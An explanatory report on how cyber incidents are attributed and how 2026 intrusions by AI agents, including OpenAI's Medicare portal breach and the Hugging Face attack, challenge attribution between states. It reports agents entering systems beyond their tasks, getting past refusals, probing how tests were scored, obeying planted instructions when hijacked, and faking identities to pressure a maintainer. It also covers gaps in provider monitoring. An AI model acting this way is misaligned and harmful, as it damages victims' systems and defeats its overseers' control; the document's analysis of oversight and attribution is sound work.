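# Attribution of cyber incidents caused by AI agents, and confidence-building between states

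## What is cyber attribution, and how is it normally done?

Attribution means identifying the machine, the person or organisation, and the responsible party behind a cyber incident. It is hard because intrusions with different causes can leave the same traces. A login from a foreign server and a copied database can result from a government's order, a criminal's scheme, or software that malfunctioned without anyone intending harm.

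That last possibility was marginal until AI agents arrived. These are AI models connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that carry out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. In 2026 some agents broke into outside systems that nobody had told them to enter. A government that finds an intruder in its network may respond with a protest, sanctions or force, so a wrong guess about the cause is dangerous. States have long used confidence-building measures to manage similar dangers in military affairs. Such measures are agreed practices, such as a hotline or advance notice, that lower the risk of one state misreading another. What they could do for AI incidents depends a good deal on how investigators do attribution.

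### The machine, the person and the responsible party

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, Herbert Lin observes that "who is responsible?" can be answered by naming a machine, the person who launched the intrusion, or the party ultimately responsible for it. In his invented example, an intruder named George, sitting at a keyboard in Greece, takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that George has taken over from its owner, Karen. George is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, and the group's head is a close friend of a senior officer in the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. Two weeks before the intrusion, the officer complained to this friend over dinner about some activity at a Defense Department site in San Francisco, though neither man mentioned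 hacking.

Lin thinks one could make a plausible case for holding Greece, China, the crime group or Russia responsible. More forensic work would not settle the matter, because what counts as responsibility is a legal and political question. He borrows a scale of state involvement from the security scholar Jason Healey, in which a government may prohibit hacking but fail to stop it, tolerate it, encourage it, direct it, or conduct it with its own forces. Responsibility is clear enough when a government directs or conducts the hacking. The dinner conversation falls somewhere near encouragement, if it counts as state involvement at all.

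Which of the three answers matters depends on the asker's purpose. An administrator whose files are disappearing needs to identify the machine so that he can block it, even though Karen is innocent. A prosecutor needs to identify George. A government that wants to deter the next intrusion needs to identify the party behind George, since that party can always replace him. An investigation can therefore succeed for one purpose and be nearly useless for another. Finding Karen's computer may stop the damage within minutes, but it gives a foreign ministry no grounds for accusing anyone.

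Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide attribution into three levels according to the questions investigators ask. At the tactical level, they ask technical questions about how the intruder got in and what the intruder did once inside. At the operational level, analysts compare competing hypotheses about the design of the whole campaign and the profile of whoever ran it. At the strategic level, senior analysts and political leaders ask who is responsible, why they did it, and what response would be appropriate. Rid and Buchanan add communication as a separate task because they think an attribution is of little use if nobody is persuaded by it.

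Investigations do not follow a fixed order. They often begin with a technical alarm, but a tip from an intelligence source can start one at the top level, and new details keep sending analysts back to old hypotheses. Certainty generally falls at higher levels of analysis. Log files can show which flaw an intruder used but not the motive, and collecting more of them does not help much. Other kinds of sources do help, and Rid and Buchanan use the intelligence community's word "aperture" for the range of sources that an investigation can draw on. They conclude that states with large intelligence services have an advantage over even the best private security companies.

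### The evidence, step by step

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, US government investigators first examine the intruder's methods, any malicious software, and the effects of the attack. They then look for the infrastructure behind it and combine this evidence with what government and industry analysts know about an attacker's likely aims. The starting point is usually an indicator of compromise, a technical sign of unauthorized access such as a single internet address, the digital fingerprint of a file that matches known malicious software, or a sequence of actions that defenders have seen before.

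**Addresses and servers.** Every computer that connects to another over the internet uses a numerical address, and public registries show which internet provider holds that address. In Lin's scenario, the investigators can then subpoena the provider to learn which customer was using the address at the time. This may fail because providers keep some of the relevant logs only briefly, and some providers put many customers behind one shared address. If it succeeds, it leads to Karen, and the investigators need a warrant to examine her machine for the next link in the chain. They would have needed Brazil's help if she had lived there.

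How an attacker got a server affects what an investigator can learn from it. The owner of a hijacked computer like Karen's knows nothing about the attack, but a company that rents out servers has registration records and perhaps logs. Equipment that the attacker owns and maintains may reveal his physical location. Since setting up new infrastructure takes time and money, groups tend to reuse servers, which lets investigators link one intrusion to another.

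**Malicious code.** Programmers reuse code that works, so shared components can link one attack to another. Researchers concluded with reasonable certainty that the people who wrote Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, also wrote a later spying program named Duqu, because the two shared key components that were not in wide circulation. Most code is less distinctive. Rid and Buchanan point out that some modules are so common among intruders that finding one does little to identify who used it.

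The difficulty of writing and testing a piece of code is also evidence of who made it. Stuxnet exploited four or five previously unknown software flaws. Its builders needed detailed knowledge of the Iranian plant and had to have centrifuges of the same type to test it on. Very few governments, and probably no private group, could have built it.

**Habits of work.** Intruders have routines, such as a preferred kind of deceptive email or a usual way of moving between computers or packing up stolen files. Practitioners call these tactics, techniques and procedures. The standard catalogue is ATT&CK, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Dataminr's *The Importance of the Diamond Model for Cyber Threat Intelligence* dates it to 2013. In ATT&CK, a tactic is the purpose of a step, such as gaining entry or stealing data, and a technique is one way to achieve it. The catalogue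 also records which techniques researchers have seen known groups use, so an analyst can label each step of a new intrusion and compare the result with those profiles.

Investigators rely heavily on this comparison because, as Kuehn (2023) notes, they seldom catch attackers in the act. They reconstruct the intrusion afterwards from the traces it left and look for a known group that works the same way. A match on popular techniques is weak evidence by itself, since many groups use them.

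Attackers' working hours and language can suggest where they come from. In 2014 US prosecutors indicted five officers of the Chinese army for hacking American companies. The officers had switched off their malicious software's requests for instructions at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. The security company CrowdStrike attributed another campaign to Russia partly because the attackers had mostly assembled their programs during the Russian working day. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found Spanish configuration settings in a spying program, along with colloquialisms that it thought a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use. Rid and Buchanan treat such evidence only as corroboration, because a careful attacker can fake it.

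An intruder's choice of targets can suggest who is responsible. Stolen card numbers suggest thieves, stolen product designs suggest a competitor or a state that spies for its industries, and stolen military or diplomatic papers suggest an intelligence service. Sometimes the software itself shows what the intruder was looking for. Software used in a campaign that came to light in 2014 contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue". Inferring purpose from targets requires the investigator to assume that the intruder went after these files because someone wanted them.

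**Intercepts and human sources.** The strongest evidence about who gave an order usually comes from intelligence gathering rather than the victim's computers. A spy in a political leader's office may know of the order. Intercepted communications, known as signals intelligence, may show officials discussing it. An intelligence service may also have planted monitoring software in a rival's network beforehand. Lin cites reports that such software helped the United States attribute the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea.

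An early case shows how much other sources can add to digital forensics. In 1998 American officials discovered that foreign spies had been taking files from the Defense Department, NASA, universities and defence contractors, an operation they named Moonlight Maze. FBI investigators at first had more data than they could handle. A military task force then joined them and added intercepts and human sources to the forensic record. It also checked old overhead photographs of suspect buildings for recently installed communications equipment. The combined evidence, rather than the digital traces alone, allowed the Americans to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

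Intruders' mistakes also help investigators identify them. A CrowdStrike researcher once used website registration data to link an intruder's online handle to a man's name. The researcher then found the man's photo album and used a folder labelled "office" to identify the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

No single item on this list is enough to show who was responsible, but together they can be persuasive. Lin illustrates this with several radars that each make a faint sighting at the same spot. If the radars are independent, they are unlikely all to be wrong. If each of four sightings had an even chance of being a false alarm, the chance that all four were false would be one in sixteen. The argument holds only if the clues are independent, so a keyboard setting and a work schedule faked by the same person count as one clue.

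The best-known public example of such a case is a 2013 report by the security company Mandiant on a group it called APT1, which had spied on a broad range of victims since 2006. Mandiant traced much of the traffic to blocks of addresses in Shanghai and noticed that the operators' keyboards were mostly set to simplified Chinese. It then built profiles of individual operators. Mueller recalls that the report connected one of them, who went by "ugly gorilla", with a real man, Wang Dong, though Lin describes Mandiant as far less sure of the names than of the online identities. (A Wang Dong is the first defendant listed in the 2014 indictment.) Mandiant pointed to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army as the responsible party because its mission, resources and location all matched the group's. It conceded that another secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers could instead have been doing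 the same work just outside the unit's gates.

Such successes have shifted opinion away from the older view that anonymity on the internet makes attribution more or less hopeless, though some people still say that "electrons don't wear uniforms". Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, calls the process tedious but maintains that much of the significant activity has been attributed. That seems right for espionage campaigns that run for years, but it is less reassuring for a single intrusion that lasts a weekend, which gives investigators no habits to compare.

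### The Diamond Model

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) gave analysts a common way to record intrusions, which they still use. It describes each step of an intrusion as an event in which an adversary uses a capability (a tool or technique) over some infrastructure (such as a server) against a victim. These four features are drawn as the corners of a diamond. Lines connect the adversary to the capability and the infrastructure, and connect both of those to each other and to the victim. The basic version has no line between the victim and the adversary, so an investigator who starts with the victim has to trace the adversary through the capability or the infrastructure.

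Lin's scenario fits the model well. At first the analyst can fill in only the victim, the San Francisco computer, and one piece of infrastructure, Karen's computer. The malicious software he finds on Karen's computer is the capability. It regularly contacts an address in Greece, which is more infrastructure. Records of earlier intrusions from that address give him a list of possible adversaries, and further clues may lead him to George. Caltagirone and colleagues call this movement along the model's lines "pivoting".

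Caltagirone and colleagues also divide the adversary into two roles, the operator who carries out the intrusion and the customer who stands to benefit from it. One person may fill both roles. In George's case the customer may be someone else, and that entry stays blank until somebody learns what the FSB officer wanted. Each entry has its own confidence value, so an analyst can be sure of the server but unsure of the man. Caltagirone and colleagues expect the adversary corner to be empty for most events, at least at the time of discovery.

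Analysts then link events into threads and gather similar threads into groups. The *Threat Attribution Framework* from TrendAI, a security company, describes how the company scores the evidence for each cluster of activity and uses temporary names before it settles on a named group. Much of what companies publish as attribution therefore identifies only a pattern of behaviour. DomainTools' *Conceptualizing a Continuum of Cyber Threat Attribution* calls this "behavioral attribution" and puts it at one end of a scale, far from a finding about who is to blame.

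### What "high confidence" means

Governments tend to announce an attribution with a phrase such as "we assess with high confidence". Under US intelligence guidelines, which Lin reproduces, high confidence means that analysts have high-quality information, that the question permits a solid judgement, or both. The guidelines state that such a judgement can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but is not good enough or well corroborated enough for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary, poorly corroborated or of doubtful credibility. Security companies have adopted the scale, and Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* adds that high confidence implies few gaps in the intelligence.

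These grades describe how strong the basis for a judgement is, not how probable the judgement is. In an American estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, which Lin quotes, analysts assessed with low confidence that Iran had "probably" imported some weapons-usable material. They thought the import was likely but did not much trust their evidence. Similarly, "high confidence" does not mean a probability of something like 95 per cent.

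A government deciding how to respond to a foreign intrusion has no fixed standard of proof like a criminal court's, only a requirement to be reasonable. Lin says that leaders want more confidence when the planned response is more severe or the suspect is a powerful state. They also want it quickly, but analysts may need weeks or months to bring their sources together. Lin writes that "what is hard is prompt high-confidence attribution", and he expects leaders under political pressure to accept more doubt than they would like.

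The public then sees only part of the government's evidence. In October 2016 two US agencies blamed the Russian government for the hack of the Democratic National Committee, but their statement provided no evidence, as *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* notes. This is fairly typical. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* compared several countries' statements and found that only some mentioned evidence and few gave a level of confidence.

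Governments usually withhold evidence to protect their sources. An implant in a rival's network is useful only while the rival does not know about it, and publishing a telling detail may endanger a human source. Companies also withhold evidence. Google warns users when it believes a state has attacked them, but declines to explain how it knows. Publication also alerts the intruders. The Spanish-language spies took down their operation within an hour of Kaspersky's report on them, and APT1 went quiet for 41 days after Mandiant's report.

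Rid and Buchanan think that governments publish too little detail about their attributions. Published detail makes an accusation more credible, lets outside experts correct or extend it, and helps other potential victims defend themselves. The Sony case supports the first point. When the US government publicly accused North Korea, outside critics called the evidence weak and suspected a disgruntled employee. If a government's own citizens doubt its evidence, an accused state can be expected to do the same, and a third state has very little information with which to judge between them.

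### Where an AI agent does not fit

All these methods share a rarely defended assumption that an intrusion has a human author whose purpose can be inferred from what he did. Caltagirone and colleagues state it in their first axiom, which holds that behind every intrusion event there is an adversary taking a step "towards an intended goal". For Lin, attribution usually becomes a question only once somebody has determined that there was foul play, and errant behaviour with other causes falls outside it. He allows that the perpetrator might be a computer program, but one "set by someone to run autonomously", so a person is still involved. Rid and Buchanan discuss unintended damage, as when an intruder who is only exploring a network accidentally causes a power cut, but that intruder still meant to be in the network.

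An AI agent can break into a computer system without anyone intending it to. It may do so as a way of finishing the task it was working on, in which case no one's interest in the victim explains the choice of target. Working hours and language can also mislead investigators, because an agent can operate at any hour and write in any major language. If it shows a level of skill that investigators associate with governments, the reasoning that worked for Stuxnet would lead them to blame a state that had nothing to do with the incident.

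Of Lin's three answers, the first, the machine, is the easiest to apply to an AI agent, since the agent runs on a machine that has an address. The second, the human perpetrator, fits less well, because a person did start the agent and give it instructions, but perhaps not instructions to cause the incident. The third, the party ultimately responsible, remains an open question.

Lin gives one example that is close to an incident caused by an AI agent, though it involves no computers. A warship from an imaginary country, Elbonia, fires a missile that damages an American vessel in peacetime, and Elbonia says the captain acted without orders. Because states are responsible for their armed forces, Elbonia would have to prove this, for instance by prosecuting the captain or handing over the ship's message traffic. An AI agent doesn't visibly belong to a state as a warship does, so it is unclear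 who would have to prove anything. The captain also intended to fire, whereas an AI agent may cause an incident that nobody intended.

A state that finds an AI agent in its network therefore has four explanations to weigh:

- **Uninstructed breach:** the agent broke in although neither its operator, meaning the person or organisation running it, nor an outside attacker had told it to.
- **State-directed operation:** a government ordered or controlled the intrusion, whether people or AI agents carried it out.
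- **Criminal misuse:** a person or gang used the agent to break in for private ends, without a government behind them.
- **Hijacked agent:** an outsider turned somebody else's agent to his own ends, for example by planting instructions where the agent would read them or by stealing the credentials that control it.

The last of these can overlap with two of the others, because the hijacker may be a thief or an intelligence officer. In either case, the initial evidence points to the company whose agent the hijacker took over.

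## What happened when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

Of those four explanations, the one AI companies reported in 2026 was the uninstructed breach, in which an agent breaks into a system without being told to. JawaPos' *Albanese Ungkap Agen AI OpenAI Akses Portal Medicare Australia Tanpa Izin* (2026), an Indonesian news report that draws on Reuters and the Guardian, names Anthropic, Google and Meta alongside OpenAI as companies whose agents had reached outside systems. The claim that nobody ordered these intrusions comes mainly from the companies, although two research organisations, METR and Redwood, investigated one case themselves. The Australian government, the best-documented victim, could say little about whether anyone ordered the intrusion because it did not know about it until OpenAI wrote to it.

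### The Medicare statistics portal

Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that administers it, runs a public website with statistics, including figures on medical spending. In June 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, asked an agent to research public spending on medicine during internal testing of its models.

Much of the public record of what followed comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, tabled them in parliament on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government body. It got into the Medicare portal at around 4 or 5 am on Friday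 19 June, eastern Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States, the date some news reports give.

Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese later told reporters that the agent had opened both public and non-public files (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). The non-public material consisted of aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reported that the agent also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in.

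The incident was tiny by the standards of Australian data breaches. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) listed earlier ones, including the 2022 theft of claims data on about 9.7 million customers of Medibank, the country's largest health insurer. The Medicare portal held no individual records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the effect relatively small but the incident very serious.

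Early reports also mentioned the government websites of the Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Marles said in September that the agent had used these only in ways open to ordinary users. His account doesn't quite match the tabled documents, which show that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Institute's website.

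Nobody noticed any of this at the time. The portal refused the agent access at first. Albanese described clear obstacles that had returned the answer "no", according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report from bzh.life. If those refusals set off an alarm at Services Australia, no one appears to have acted on it. Albanese said investigators would look at why government systems had missed the breach.

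OpenAI also missed the breach for more than seven weeks. Its security team came across it during a retrospective review of what the company described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". TechRadar dates the discovery to 11 August, and the tabled documents show that the team had recorded it internally by 12 August.

Another month passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". It was reasonable to spend time on that, but OpenAI could have sent a preliminary warning first. Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the notice arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is not public whether Altman knew of the breach at that point.

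OpenAI sent the notice by email at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, to an address that Services Australia keeps for public reports of security flaws. OpenAI gave the subject as a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The agency's cybersecurity team first read the email at 2.12 p.m. the next day, during its daily check of the inbox. Staff began checking the reported flaw on Monday, after the weekend. On Tuesday 15 September they confirmed the flaw and alerted the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity and signals-intelligence agency.

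The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. The delay is understandable, because an inbox for bug reports mostly receives messages about things that might go wrong. OpenAI's message described something that had already gone wrong, but its subject line made it look like a routine report. In July the law firm Allens had urged company boards, in *AI models broke out of a testing environment* (2026), to ask whether their incident plans covered autonomous AI attacks. Such plans also need a way to receive reports from those responsible for an incident.

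OpenAI emailed Australia 83 days after the breach, measured in either country's time. News reports said 84 days because they counted from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. OpenAI did not know what its agent had done for the first 53 days, then knew for about 30 days before telling Australia. The 83 days do not include the nine days that followed inside the Australian government.

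### How Australia responded

Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time, while attending the UN General Assembly in New York. "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all," he said, and he objected to the use of a public mailbox almost as strongly as to the delay. The tabled messages show that government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready. They had some reason to worry, since OpenAI had published six other instances of misaligned behaviour by its agents the week before.

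Albanese phoned Altman to convey Australia's "extreme concern", and by his account Altman conceded that there were "issues with protocols" at OpenAI. Albanese had met Donald Trump, the US president, in New York that week. He declined to say whether he had raised the breach with Trump, according to MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI agent 'infiltrated' Australian government website, PM says*. It is therefore unknown whether the two governments discussed it. The company had sent the news to a mailbox, without using any line between governments like the one that Washington announced with Beijing the next day.

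The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) began a rapid review on the day of the announcement. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* follow OpenAI's account in describing the incident as "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task". They cover whether reporting duties, the handling of incidents within government, the obligations of AI companies and the criminal law are adequate, but not whether anybody ordered the intrusion. The review therefore started from OpenAI's account of the cause, although the forensic investigation was still under way. Australia may have had private reasons to trust that account, and an American company admitting to an embarrassing accident is fairly believable.

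Albanese had promised that there would "obviously be legal consequences", and Marles thought the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. No prosecution has followed. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because no one had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law, but the police answer does not establish that, because they had not investigated.

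At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that they currently decided for themselves whether to notify a victim, according to the Reuters story in The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. By that account, OpenAI's email of 10 September was voluntary, so even if it came too late, it did not break a legal duty to report.

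The government intends to change this. On 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. The third, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Albanese put it more strongly, telling reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting. He also promised an AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties and evaluate models independently. Officials will work with the police on options for a new offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. The legislation is due in parliament in 2027, and OpenAI will probably face no consequences for the Medicare breach itself.

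The length of the reporting period is still undecided, and when it begins may matter just as much. A deadline that starts when a company discovers a breach could have eliminated most of the 30 days during which OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach but had not disclosed it. It would not have shortened the preceding 53 days, when OpenAI had not yet discovered the breach.

The government released the recommendations but not the review's findings or the report itself, so the public has no official explanation of why an intruder could get into a government website without setting off an alarm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said in November that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. By that estimate, OpenAI's email sat in the inbox too long, at 36 hours.

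### Hugging Face

By contrast, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers to share, noticed the intruder but did not learn who it was until later.

The attack ran from Saturday 11 to Monday 13 July and reached Hugging Face's production environment, the systems that serve its users. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, when the source was not yet public. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July that a swarm of its own agents had likely carried out the attack. Sibenco's overview of that summer's disclosures records that OpenAI announced this on 21 July. The dates do not show whether Hugging Face's announcement prompted OpenAI to search its own records.

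Hugging Face said it was defending itself with an AI model whose built-in restrictions stopped it from containing the intrusion. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill. ORX's *OpenAI agent autonomously conducts cyberattack at tech firm in testing* reports that OpenAI admitted it had switched off the safeguards it applies to its public products and had relied on the isolation of the test environment to contain the agents. A defender who studied only the intruders' behaviour would have seen a large, competent attack with no obvious restraint, and an attack by a hostile intelligence service might look the same.

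OpenAI's own report on the incident drew harsh criticism. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes Jake Williams, one of the security advisory firm's experts, who called an oversight by OpenAI "nothing short of negligence". His colleague Jessica Hebenstreit thought the published details made the company look worse than before. Both are outsiders judging with hindsight, but the dates partly support them, because OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it with its own agents.

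The Australian Signals Directorate and other bodies later drew attention to the Hugging Face incident. At the time, nobody in Canberra knew about the Medicare breach, which had happened more than three weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

### Breaches found in test records

Anthropic found its cases by reviewing old test runs. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests in which the testers had unintentionally given them internet access. Anadolu Agency reported that month that the faulty tests dated back to April and that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Code from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. It is unclear when Anthropic first spotted the breaches or when it told the three organisations. If the earliest breach happened in April, its victim may have gone three months or more without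 an explanation.

According to the Ukrainian report mentioned above, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. The report calls this the first known case of an AI leaving a controlled test and entering real systems. That claim looks doubtful if Anthropic's dates are right, because some of Anthropic's faulty tests took place in April. Meta has also disclosed a case. Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models for security risks, was involved in both the Google and Meta tests. It is not known who the victims were, when they were told, or whether any of them had noticed something on their own.

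On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing AI models, reported its own results from 122 runs, each of which was one attempt by an agent at a task. Testers often choose tasks that invite hacking and may remove the restrictions that ordinary customers get, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face case. The results can therefore show that an agent is capable of overstepping its task under such conditions, but a government cannot use them to estimate how many of the agents now at work on the internet will do so.

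### American agencies and a German wiki

News of further government victims came within days of Albanese's press conference. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* reported that OpenAI's agents had entered websites of the US Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and American universities. The Associated Press wrote more cautiously that the agents had "probed" government sites over the summer, which may mean only that they tested the sites for weaknesses without getting in. The public accounts do not settle which happened, and it is also unclear whether the agencies noticed anything.

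The American cases also cast some doubt on descriptions of the Medicare breach as the first time an AI agent had hacked a government website, because their exact dates are not public and some may have come earlier. According to FBC News' paraphrase, Albanese spoke of dozens of cases in which agents had wrongfully accessed "classified information". That is probably an overstatement. None of the cases described here involved classified material, as far as anyone has said, and the government said the Medicare portal held non-sensitive statistics.

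Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again* reports that two independent researchers searching the open web found two months of activity by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki, a website that its users write together. OpenAI's own monitoring had caught none of it. The trade magazine adds that OpenAI disclosed the episode only when the story was about to break anyway. It is not known whether the wiki's operators had noticed anything. The changes were publicly visible for two months, which suggests that at least some of the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring had little to do with how well the agents hid.

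### The delays compared

| Case | Date of act | Date found | Found by | Days until the victim heard | Border crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June, Australian time | 11 or 12 August | OpenAI, reviewing past runs | 83 | Yes, from a US company to the Australian government |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | By 16 July | The victim | Victim already knew; OpenAI identified the source 7 days after the attack ended | Unknown; both companies are American |
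| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unknown; disclosed 30 July | Anthropic, reviewing past runs | Unknown | Unknown |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Test case (Meta) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| US government and university sites (OpenAI) | Summer | Unknown; public by 25 September | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently not |
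| German wiki (OpenAI) | Over two months, dates unknown | Unknown | Two outside researchers | Unknown | Apparently yes |

Many cells in the table are marked "unknown", so any pattern is tentative. In the two cases where the provider is known to have discovered the breach first, Medicare and Anthropic's three organisations, it did so by reading old records weeks or months later. Live monitoring by providers caught none of the cases whose discovery is public. The only victim known for certain to have noticed for itself was a technology company attacked by about 700 agents at once, by METR's count, which was much more conspicuous than a single agent looking up health statistics.

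All the developers in the table are American, but the table is little evidence of how Chinese agents behave. The cases became public because a company chose to disclose them or because outsiders happened to look, so an incident that was neither disclosed nor discovered, in China or anywhere else, would not appear. Victims may also stay silent, since a government that finds an unexplained intruder in its network has good reasons to keep quiet while it investigates.

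The risk of one state misreading another depends less on the total delay than on how long a victim knows about an intrusion without knowing its source. For Hugging Face, that period lasted at least four days, from its announcement on 16 July to OpenAI's finding on 20 July. Australia had no such period, because Services Australia learned from the same email that there had been a breach and whose agent was responsible.

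That was luck of a sort, because it depended on the portal failing to raise an alarm. If the Australian Signals Directorate had spotted the intruder on the morning of 19 June, its analysts would have seen someone get past a refusal, open non-public government files and write to an internal server. They would have started asking which state or criminal group was interested in Medicare. It is not publicly known whether the portal's records would have pointed them towards OpenAI. If they had phoned the company that day, its staff could not have confirmed anything without searching their own records, because OpenAI did not discover the breach until August.

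## What evidence shows whether an agent was ordered to attack?

A victim can often work out what an intruder did in its network. It is harder to find out whether anyone ordered the intruder to do it, because the best evidence is held by the provider, the company that runs the AI model and keeps records of its use. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a problem of split evidence. The victim has the traffic and the damage but does not know which company's model was involved or whose account was used. The provider has logs that identify the account, but it runs many sessions at once and cannot quickly find the right one from an outside complaint. Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated one side of the July 2026 attack, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

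### What counts as an order

On 16 October 2026, three American agencies formally defined the uninstructed case as an "SI control incident". The definition appears in voluntary practices written by NIST, the national standards institute, and two security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, such an incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed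 the action, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

An agent that obeys instructions planted by an outsider therefore counts as instructed, and so does a model secretly altered to misbehave. Of the four explanations a victim state can consider, only the uninstructed breach is a control incident. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, calls the exclusion of hijacked agents a blind spot. The narrow definition makes sense for attribution, because when an agent has been hijacked, there is a hijacker to find.

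A victim still needs some way to tell whether an incident fits the definition. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays an objection from an article sponsored by BeyondTrust that an agent's intent is mostly unknown during an incident, and the investigator has only an identity, its permissions and a list of actions. The objection seems right, although BeyondTrust sells identity security and so has a commercial interest in making it.

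It is also unclear how specific an order has to be. OpenAI had told the agents in the Hugging Face case to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. A government could ask an agent for all the information it can find on a neighbouring state's health spending, and the agent could break into a system to get it without being told to. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates three findings that can be hard to tell apart in such a case: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Each finding needs its own evidence, because establishing one does not establish another. Most of the evidence a victim can collect is about whose system acted.

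### What the victim can see

Investigators have long used the choice of targets to tell spies from thieves, but it is less useful for recognising accidents. An agent on a research task looks wherever information is held, and governments hold a lot of it. Targets can also mislead an investigator who assumes that only governments break into other governments' systems. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who used two American companies' models to compromise several Mexican government bodies.

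A victim's best evidence that a breach was not ordered is probably what the intruder took and what it ignored. The agent in the Medicare portal was researching public spending on medicine and took aggregate statistics. The agents at Hugging Face were looking for solutions to problems they had failed to solve, according to an MIT Technology Review account relayed by Lebanon24, while METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. Either way, the material was useful for a test and had little resale value. It would be hard to explain why a thief would take it and leave behind passwords that could be sold.

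But the victim has to recognise the pattern. Hugging Face hosts AI datasets, so its staff could guess why an AI system might take one. A health agency would find it harder to tell whether a research agent or a foreign ministry had taken its spending figures. The intruder may also have taken little because it was on a first visit or was interrupted.

An intruder's pace is easier to measure but much less informative. An intruder that sends several requests a second for hours is not a person at a keyboard, but it may be ordinary scanning software, which works just as fast as an AI agent. If it is an agent, all four explanations remain possible, because an agent works quickly whoever is behind it. Pauses might be more useful, because an agent has to wait while an operator reads and approves each stage, but the victim cannot distinguish such a pause from one caused by a slow model or an overloaded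 server.

Investigators have usually treated deceit as a sign of human purpose, and AI agents weaken that inference too. During a UK AI Security Institute test in July, one agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that no outside hacker had to instruct the agent to do this, although the testers had disabled some safeguards.

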